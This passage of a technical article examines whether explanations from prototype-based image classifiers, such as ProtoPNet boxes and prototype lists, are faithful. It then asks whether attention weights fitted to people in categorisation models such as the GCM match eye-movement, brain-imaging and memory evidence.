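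Nothing in ProtoPNet's training discourages this. The training labels specify only the species, and the penalties apply to distances between cells and prototypes, regardless of which parts of the photograph influenced the cells' values. The problem resembles the blending of neighbouring words in language models.

The rectangle adds two problems. Some pixels are always in the top 5 per cent, so every prototype gets a rectangle, even when its best match is poor. If those pixels are scattered, the rectangle also includes everything between them.

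### Changing the pixels outside the box

If a box contains what the prototype matched, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they take the prototype with the highest similarity and draw its box. They then alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that similarity as much as possible.

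Their box contains the top 10 per cent of pixels, while the box in ProtoPNet's own explanations contains the top 5. Their box is therefore at least as large and leaves fewer pixels outside it to alter, so the smaller box would probably have done no better.

They measure three effects on the explanation:

- **Change of location.** This is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
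- **Loss of similarity.** This is the fall in the prototype's highest similarity, as a percentage of the original value.
- **Change of rank.** This is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.

They also record how far the network's accuracy falls.

To correct the misalignment, Sacha and colleagues change the training in two ways. They run each training image through the network twice, masking everything outside one prototype's active region the second time, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps. In half of the training images, they also grey out one to six random rectangles or cover them with noise.

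They tested ProtoPNet and three models that build on it. TesNet replaces the distance with a projection onto the prototype, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. All four used the same convolutional network, ResNet-34, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Network | Change of location | Loss of similarity | Change of rank | Accuracy before and after alteration |
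|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, corrected | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, corrected | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
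| ProtoTree, corrected | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

In the original ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could reduce the similarity that the explanation attributed to the inside by almost a quarter. The correction nearly eliminated this effect without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs, but it did little for ProtoPool. The corrected figures slightly overstate the improvement, because Sacha and colleagues tried nine versions of the correction for each network and the table shows the one with the best overall results.

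Much of the improvement came from the random rectangles. With those alone, ProtoPNet's loss of similarity fell to 5.0 per cent, and its accuracy rose to 78.6 per cent on unaltered photographs and 77.0 per cent on altered ones. The penalty alone, at its highest setting, cut the loss of similarity to 2.9 per cent, but accuracy on altered photographs was only 66.5 per cent, lower than for the original network. The extra pass through the network also made training take about 40 per cent longer, while the rectangles added almost no time.

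The loss of similarity also depends on the convolutional network. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG16, the uncorrected ProtoPNet lost only 7.0 per cent of its similarity. They think the likely reason is VGG16's narrower receptive field.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than the change of location or the loss of similarity, which each concern a single prototype. A photograph of a bird may match one prototype at the head and another at the wing. Altering everything outside the head's box also alters the wing, so the decision could change even if both boxes were in the right place.

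The test also searches for the alteration outside the box that most reduces similarity. A large drop shows that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but not how much they contributed in the original photograph. The altered photographs are unlike anything the original networks trained on, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. A small drop does not prove that the box is right, because a different search might have found a more damaging alteration.

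### Limiting the area each cell draws on

Djoumessi and colleagues prevent the problem by changing the convolutional network. Their Proto-BagNet uses a BagNet, in which each cell depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, regardless of how the network is trained.

They also made each prototype affect only its own class, and averaged its similarity over its five best-matching cells instead of using only the best one. They added one penalty to keep the similarity maps sparse and another to push the prototypes apart. Without the second penalty, the network had learned several copies of the same prototype. Copies split the contribution of a single pattern, just as duplicated features split an attention weight.

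The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. The test set had 498 scans, 248 of them with drusen. The table compares accuracy with and without prototypes for the two sizes of receptive field.

| | ResNet-50 (427 by 427 pixels) | BagNet (33 by 33 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| No prototypes | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Prototypes | 99.8% (ProtoPNet) | 96.8% (Proto-BagNet) |

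Without prototypes, the small receptive field lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so it is probably not the main reason for Proto-BagNet's lower accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues say that some of their other changes improve explanations but reduce accuracy. Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed one. That difference would matter in a screening programme, although Djoumessi and colleagues describe Proto-BagNet's performance as comparable to that of the other networks.

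To test whether the explanations were faithful, they masked everything in each test scan except the patches that best matched the prototypes. The network's outputs and its ability to separate healthy from diseased scans hardly changed. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the masked area cannot affect the cells that determined the decision. The result does confirm that masking created no new and better matches elsewhere. When they also masked the patches that matched the disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

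An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 test scans, and 84 per cent of the patches that the network picked out contained some. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but it would not have made them faithful if the cells had used information from the whole scan.

A small receptive field does not help if the explanation still draws a rectangle around the top 5 per cent of pixels. When Djoumessi and colleagues did this, the rectangle covered the entire retina even for Proto-BagNet, because high similarities were spread across the scan. They recommend showing the receptive field of the best-matching cell instead, which is a patch small enough to be informative for Proto-BagNet but most of the scan for ProtoPNet.

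This design works well for drusen because they fit inside a 33-pixel patch. A network that had to recognise a bird's overall shape would need larger patches, so its explanations would be less precise.

### How many comparisons guarantee a decision

Even with accurate boxes, an explanation that shows only a few prototypes may leave out some that the decision depended on. In the penguin example, an explanation limited to the most similar prototype would show only the royal beak, with a similarity of 8. Soria and colleagues describe another image with the same royal beak, but with similarities of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the emperor neck patch. The emperor now scores higher, 137 to 115, although the royal beak is still the most similar prototype. The same explanation would therefore fit two opposite decisions.

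An abductive latent explanation is a set of comparisons with prototypes that rules this out. Any image that agrees with the set must get the same classification. ("Latent" refers to the learned features, as opposed to the pixels.) The simplest method for finding such a set works as follows:

1. List the prototype with the highest similarity.
2. Every prototype not on the list must have a similarity between zero and the lowest one listed. For each competing class, set the unlisted similarities within these limits to whatever values favour that class most.
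3. If the original class still wins against every competitor, stop. Otherwise, add the next most similar prototype and repeat.

With only the royal beak on the list, the other similarities could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor would win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, with its similarity of 3, limits the remaining three to 3 or less. The worst case is then 95 to 81 in favour of the royal penguin, so these two comparisons guarantee the decision. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its low similarity limits how strong the rest of the evidence for the emperor can be.

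Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven data sets and calculated how many prototypes the list needed on average. Each network started with ten prototypes per class.

| Data set | Prototypes | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Car models | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Everyday objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
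| Cats and dogs by breed | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every data set except the digits, the average number of prototypes needed for a decision was above ten, the number ProtoPNet has for each class. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations for these networks are misleading. The averages don't establish that, because the average of 12.3 for the car models could arise if most decisions needed fewer than ten prototypes and a few needed very many. The conclusion is more convincing for the birds and the flowers.

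"Misleading" also has a strict meaning here. A list is misleading if any combination of the unlisted similarities could change the decision, even one that no real photograph would produce. Such a list may still be a good description of what counted most, but it doesn't show that the omitted prototypes were too weak to matter.

On all six data sets where the network made errors, wrong decisions needed longer lists than correct ones. This is probably because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead when the network is wrong, so ruling out its competitors takes more comparisons. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long list as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

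They also tried to shorten the explanations by using geometry. The distances between prototypes are known, so a cell's distance from one prototype limits its distance from the others. If a cell is 1 unit from prototype p, and p is 5 units from q, the cell must be between 4 and 6 units from q. The method adds pairs of a cell and a prototype until they guarantee the decision, then removes pairs until every one left is needed. A smaller set made of other pairs might still exist.

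The geometric method needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 possible pairs for correctly classified birds, and all of them for misclassified birds. Soria and colleagues accept that people could not understand explanations this large, but see the size as a finding about prototype networks rather than a flaw in the method.

In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The table gives the average length of the list on the bird photographs, with its standard deviation. In the Gaussian network, each prototype is a probability distribution instead of a single point.

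| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

PIP-Net needed the fewest prototypes, at almost the same accuracy as ProtoPNet. Its design makes guarantees easier because no similarity can exceed 1 and the final weights are never negative and mostly zero. Listing every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class therefore gives that class's exact score, and the limit of 1 restricts how high any competing class can score. A version of the method that starts from this list needed an average of 30 prototypes for the cats and dogs and 103 for the flowers.

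For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network, the standard deviation is about twice the average or more, so a few photographs with very long lists must account for much of the average. Many decisions probably need far fewer prototypes than the averages in the table. This is a good reason to calculate the list for each decision instead of always showing the top ten, and the simple method took only about a second per bird photograph for ProtoPNet. The geometric methods were much slower, and for TesNet and the Gaussian network they did not finish on the bird photographs in the time allowed.

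The number of prototypes required also varies between networks of the same design. The ProtoPNet in the 2025 paper needed an average of 239 across all bird photographs, whether classified correctly or not, while the one in the 2026 paper needed 314, though both were about 84 per cent accurate. It is therefore better to test the network in question than to rely on a published average.

When the full list is too long to show, an explanation can give the signed contributions of the top few prototypes and the combined contribution of all the others, so the reader can see how much of the decision the top few leave out. In the penguin example, this would be +80 for the royal beak and −12 for everything else.

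These guarantees cover the similarities between cells and prototypes, but not the boxes. A set of comparisons can guarantee that a bird is a woodpecker even if every box in the explanation is in the wrong place. To show where the evidence is, the network also needs cells with small receptive fields, as in Proto-BagNet.

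## When the weights are fitted to people

A trained classifier calculates its answers with its weights, so changing a weight and watching the output is a fair test of what the weight does. When a psychologist fits the generalized context model (GCM) to a person's answers, the weights belong to the model, so researchers can't change one and watch how the person's answers change. Testing whether the weights describe the person's attention requires other evidence, which researchers have looked for in eye movements, brain activity and memory.

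### Nine items and a feature nobody needs

Much of the argument concerns one small set of categories, the 5-4 structure, which Medin and Schaffer introduced in 1978. It has five training items in category A and four in category B. Each item has four features, each with a value of 0 or 1.

| Item | Features 1 to 4 | Item | Features 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | B1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| A2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | B2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
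| A3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | B3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| A4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | B4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | | |

The other seven combinations are for testing people on items they have not seen. Someone who answered A whenever feature 1 had the value 1, and B otherwise, would be right about seven of the nine training items. The same rule gives seven correct answers with feature 3, six with feature 4 and five with feature 2. People can classify all nine items without feature 2, because every A item has the value 1 on at least two of the other three features and every B item has it on at most one.

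Items A1 and A2 differ only on feature 2, but exemplar and prototype models make opposite predictions about which is easier. Prototype models predict that A1 is easier because it looks more like a typical A. Exemplar models predict that A2 is easier because it differs by one feature from two other A items and by at least two from every B item, whereas A1 differs by one feature from two B items. The table gives the probability of a correct answer at c = 6, where each prototype is the average of its category.

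| Model | Weights | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | equal | 0.749 | 0.901 |
| GCM | none on feature 2, the rest equal | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Prototype | equal | 0.782 | 0.726 |
| Prototype | none on feature 2, the rest equal | 0.818 | 0.818 |

If people do better on A2 than on A1, a GCM can reproduce this by giving feature 2 some weight. A prototype model can't reproduce it whatever the weights are, and it comes closest on this pair when feature 2 has zero weight.

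### One set of answers, three sets of weights

Suppose someone classifies the nine training items exactly as a GCM with equal weights and c = 6 would. Fitting a prototype model to those answers, with c free and every item counting equally, gives quite different weights. The fitted weights also depend on whether the prototypes are the category averages or the most typical values (1111 for A and 0000 for B).

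| Model fitted | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prototypes at the averages | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Prototypes at 1111 and 0000 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The two prototype models make identical predictions for every item, so no answers this person could give would show whether the weight on feature 2 is 0.12 or 0.03. The weights differ because the averages are only 0.1 apart on feature 2, and the feature needs more weight to have the same effect as it has between prototypes that are 1 apart.

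Answers can distinguish the GCM from the prototype models, which miss this person's probabilities by about five percentage points on average. Real data are noisier, and the true model is unknown. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reports that Mack, Preston and Love fitted both kinds of model to the same people's answers and found that they fitted about equally well.

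In that study, people classified animals by eight equally useful features, but the weights in the exemplar model fitted to the first tests ranged from 0.08 for the pattern to 0.18 for the nose. People may have noticed noses more, or the difference may be estimation error. Either way, a larger fitted weight doesn't show that someone had found the feature more useful.

### The dispute over the GCM's weights

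By 2000, researchers had published thirty sets of results with the 5-4 structure, and the GCM usually fitted them better than a prototype model did. Smith and Minda (2000) argued in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* that exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's better performance on training items, and that other models fitted equally well once they could do the same. An important qualitative result that exemplar theory predicts also did not appear overall.

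One objection to the GCM's fitted weights was that they were psychologically implausible because they put too much attention on features that helped little. Psychologists generally assumed that learners shift attention to the useful features, and the prototype model's weights looked more like those of an efficient learner.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the inefficiency lowers accuracy. In a GCM with c = 6, equal weights give a mean probability of 0.819 for the correct category over the nine training items, and dropping feature 2 raises it to 0.839. A learner who put a quarter of their attention on feature 2 would lose two percentage points, which they might never notice.

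Choosing between the exemplar and prototype models also leaves out many alternatives. In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms refitted the thirty data sets with 780 models, covering every way of dividing each category into groups and storing one average per group. The exemplar and prototype models are the two extremes. On average across the data sets, the exemplar model ranked first and the prototype model 155th. But the exemplar model was the outright best for only two of the thirty data sets, and 25 different models came first on at least one.

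Each of the 780 models has its own fitted weights. A researcher who reports the GCM's weights because it does best on average may be reporting the weights of a model that was not the best for that data set. The best model also changed with the conditions. When people had to answer quickly, a slightly modified prototype model did best and the exemplar model fell to 81st. Some of this variation could be noise, since luck partly determines which of 780 models does best on any one data set.

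The pattern of answers may not even show whether people compared stored items. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, showed that a single exemplar model can account for many results that others had explained by rules or prototypes. This counts in the exemplar model's favor, but it makes the weights harder to interpret, because the GCM might still fit the answers of someone who used a rule. Its weights would then describe a comparison that never took place.

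### Eye movements as a second measurement

Rehder and Hoffman tested the objection in *Thirty-Something Categorization Results Explained* (2005) by recording students' eye movements while they learned the 5-4 structure. The students' fixations matched the weights estimated by the GCM but not those estimated by the prototype model. Rehder and Hoffman concluded that the GCM's weights were realistic and that learners don't always distribute attention in the best way.

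Comparing the weights with eye movements is a stronger test than comparing fits again, because the eye movements weren't used to estimate the weights. In the data that Braunlich and Love compared with SEA, people looked at the least useful feature on most trials, although an efficient learner would have stopped looking at it. So Smith and Minda's argument from efficiency fails. But agreement between the weights and gaze doesn't prove that people compared each item with stored examples.

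An earlier experiment shows why gaze seemed a good standard. Rehder and Hoffman (2003), in *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, gave each of 72 students one of four tasks with three features. Each feature was one of two symbols, such as a question mark or an exclamation mark, and the features were so far apart on the screen that students had to move their eyes to read them. In the task where one feature determined the category, 17 of 18 students ended up looking only at that feature, and in the task that needed two features, 16 of 18 ended up looking only at those two.

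Averaging these data hides how individual students learned. In the one-feature task, the average number of features that students looked at fell gradually, as Kruschke's ALCOVE would predict, but only one of the 18 students shifted gradually. Fifteen shifted abruptly, broadly like the student who looked at two or three features on nearly every trial up to the 21st and only at the right one from the 22nd onwards, having made the last error around trial 20. A GCM fitted to pooled answers from the middle of training could return moderate weights on all three features, halfway between the two states that students were actually in.

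Another student kept looking at all three features even after learning to classify every item correctly. Rehder and Hoffman suspect that this student memorised the items. Gaze can't show whether the two unnecessary features affected the student's answers.

### When the eyes follow the item

Blair and colleagues used eye tracking to test whether people use the same set of weights for every item. In their eight-item structure, feature 2 is useful only for A items and feature 3 only for B items. In two experiments, people learned to look at different features for members of different categories. They also looked at the features in a consistent order within a trial, guided by how informative each feature was. Blair and colleagues call this the first unequivocal demonstration that attention responds to the item in a categorisation task.

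One global set of weights cannot represent this, but it can fit the person's answers well enough to hide it. Suppose someone splits their attention evenly between features 1 and 2 for A items and between features 1 and 3 for B items, with c = 6, and so answers correctly with probability 0.907. Fitting a GCM with global weights to this person's answers gives weights of 0.366, 0.317 and 0.317 and a c of about 8.2. The fitted model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.887, only 0.02 lower.

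The person never uses all three features on the same item, although the weights suggest that they attend to all three almost equally. The evidence against the model is a few rare errors. On item 111, the person gives the answers B1 and B2 equally often, 2.4 per cent of the time each, whereas the model predicts 4.4 per cent and 0.3 per cent. That difference would be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment. Gaze recordings show directly which features the person looks at on each item, provided the features are far enough apart.

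Many participants in the second experiment never learned the categories, so the gaze patterns of those who did may not be typical of the rest. Behavioural studies by Aha and Goldstone, and by Nosofsky and Hu, also suggest that weights vary with the item. When different features matter for different items, a global weight in a GCM is therefore best treated as an average over items until a model with separate weights has been tested against it.

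### Fitted weights and visual cortex

Gaze data help little when features share one location, as a shape's size and colour do. For *Decoding the Brain’s Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, Mack, Preston and Love (2013) scanned people's brains during a 5-4 task with such stimuli, each a circle or triangle, large or small, red or green, on the left or the right. Palmeri (2013), in *An Exemplar of Model-Based Cognitive Neuroscience*, reports that patterns of brain activity fitted the exemplar model's predictions better than the prototype model's, although people's answers alone had not distinguished the two models.

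Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, used these data to test the weights themselves. Their reasoning was that if attention stretches a feature, as the GCM assumes, the feature's value should be easier to read from activity in the visual areas of the brain. The test went as follows:

1. Fit a GCM to each of the 20 participants' answers to get four attention weights per person.
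2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two values of each feature apart (red from green, for example) from that person's brain activity, and measure its accuracy on scans it has not seen.
3. Check whether features with higher weights have higher accuracy, allowing for the fact that some features are easier to decode for everyone.

Features with more weight were decoded more accurately (slope 0.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Each visual feature's role in the categories varied from person to person, so the result can't be explained just by some features being more conspicuous.

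Braunlich and Love tested whether the weights reflected differences between individuals by swapping them between participants 10,000 times, keeping each weight in the same role in the category structure. The slope from the correct pairing was larger than 99.4 per cent of the slopes from the swapped ones. A person's own weights therefore predicted their brain activity better than another person's weights from the same task, so the weights reflected more than the task itself.

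They repeated the analysis with 21 people who sorted pictures of insects by three features. This time the weights came from SUSTAIN, a model that groups similar items into clusters and learns its weights trial by trial. The slope was 0.09, larger than 97.9 per cent of the swapped slopes. Finding nearly the same relationship with another model and other stimuli makes a fluke less likely, though both confidence intervals only just exclude zero.

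The effect is also small. If the analysis used the weights on their usual scale from 0 to 1, moving half of all attention onto a feature would raise decoding accuracy by about four percentage points. Average accuracy was 91 per cent for position and 54 per cent for colour, a 37-point gap unrelated to the categories.

The study is good evidence that differences between people's fitted weights are partly real. It doesn't show that the weights are in the right proportions. It also doesn't show that the GCM's weights are better than a prototype model's, since Braunlich and Love didn't test a prototype model. A strong trace of a feature in visual cortex is evidence that the brain processed the feature, but it doesn't establish that the decision depended on it.

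### Ignored at the test, or never stored

A low fitted weight is usually taken to mean that the person chose to ignore the feature. They may instead have failed to remember it. The GCM assumes that people store every feature of every training item perfectly, so it has to attribute any neglect of a feature to attention at the time of the decision. Vance, Darby and Weichart, in *Gaze Insights into Partially-Encoded Representations of Objects and Categories* (2025), drop that assumption and split the weight in two:

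weight on feature k = (how well the person stored feature k) × (how much they use it now)

The GCM's predictions depend only on the product of how strongly a feature is stored and how fully it is used, so answers to a categorisation test can't separate the two. For example, a feature has a weight of 0.2 if it is stored at a fifth of full strength and used fully, or if it is stored perfectly and used at a fifth of full strength.

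Vance and colleagues recorded the gaze of 120 students who learned to sort invented organisms into two species. Each organism had five organelles. One always indicated the species, and the other four were less reliable. After 120 training trials, the students took two tests without feedback. In the first, they saw single organelles, some old and some new, and reported whether they had seen each one before. In the second, they classified organisms, including some in which the reliable organelle pointed to one species and most of the remaining organelles pointed to the other.

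According to a standard GCM fitted to the classification answers, 74 students relied selectively on the reliable organelle and 28 spread their attention evenly. The other 18 seemed to be guessing. If the weights described only a strategy used at the time of the decision, both groups should have remembered all the organelles. The even group remembered them about equally well, but the selective group was 15 percentage points worse at recognising the less reliable organelles than the reliable one. Students in this group had also looked more at the reliable organelle during training, before they gave the answers used to fit the weights.

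Next, Vance and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with weights based on gaze. They had five functions for converting looking time into a number from 0 to 1, one of which ignored gaze and always gave 1. Choosing one function for training and one for the test gave 25 possible models. The best model used gaze from both training and the test. The best model that assumed perfect storage did worse and could not reproduce the selective group's behaviour.

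The comparison between models isn't quite even. Gaze in training could help predict answers simply because it is a second, noisy measurement of the same strategy. The researchers also fitted the models to the recognition test, where they had not recorded gaze, and this may have disadvantaged models that relied on gaze at test. The recognition results don't have these problems and are more convincing evidence that the selective group had stored less.

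Weichart, Unger and colleagues, in *The Eyes Are the Window to the Representation*, made the same argument from the eye movements of preschool children. They also describe an experiment in which adults learned to classify by one reliable feature and remembered it much better than the other features. Young children remembered all the features well, and remembered the less reliable ones better than the adults did.

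Someone with a low weight on a feature could start using it as soon as they learned that it mattered if they had only been ignoring it, but they would have to learn the categories again if they had never stored it. A recognition test like the one Vance and colleagues used can distinguish the two cases in a few minutes. A researcher who wants to use gaze as the standard should record it during training as well as at test, because gaze at test shows only what the person is looking at now.

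### Looking at a feature without relying on it

Eye tracking is a good standard only if people look at features in proportion to how much they rely on them. In *Using Goal-Incidental Attributes to Assess the Relationship Between Selective Attention and Attribute Centrality* (2025), Chin-Parker quotes and disputes Blair and colleagues' view that the evidence justified "a fairly straightforward mapping between measures of gaze and dimensional attention". The paper uses features that people have to deal with but that don't affect what they should do. When someone chooses between a fork and a spoon, for example, only the shape of the head decides the choice, but they must also attend to the handle to pick either one up.

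The experiments used plastic objects that Chin-Parker called keys, whose heads and interiors varied in shape. Participants first judged whether pairs of keys in pictures were the same or different. They then used real keys to work a mechanism before judging pictures again. Chin-Parker measured how their looking times changed.

In the first experiment, with 50 people, only one of two shapes determined which of two boards a key would fit. As expected, people who had needed the head shape roughly doubled the time they spent looking at the head and looked less at the interior.

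All 64 people in the second experiment needed the head shape to choose the board and had to push a tool through the interior. For one group, the interior shape determined which of two tools would fit. For the other group, both tools fitted every key, so people had to steer the tool through the interior but couldn't use its shape to choose a tool. The changes in looking time were practically the same in both groups (p = 0.90 for the difference). Yet in earlier studies with these tasks, people treated features that mattered to the goal as more central to the categories when they judged similarity or sorted the keys.

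Chin-Parker's explanation is that people tend to look again at what they recently had to look at. On this view, gaze partly reflects where someone's attention has been, whether or not the feature was informative. A feature could then attract many fixations but have little influence on how the person classifies.

This is a reason to be cautious about gaze, but it does not prove that gaze misleads. People already looked at the interior far longer than at the head before they had used any keys, so its relevance may not have been able to increase that time much. In the second experiment, neither group looked at the interior longer after using the keys, not even the group that had needed it. People also had to make a same-or-different judgment about the pictures, in which both shapes mattered equally, and Chin-Parker fitted no model whose weights could be compared with the gaze.

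The 5-4 result is open to the same doubt. Students looked at a feature they didn't need, and the GCM gave it weight. If they looked at it only out of habit, the agreement between their eye movements and the fitted weight would be partly a coincidence. Items A1 and A2 differ only on that feature, so they allow a check that doesn't rely on eye movements. If more people answer the two differently than chance would plausibly produce, the feature affects their decisions. The size of the difference also depends on which items they have stored, so it doesn't measure the weight directly.
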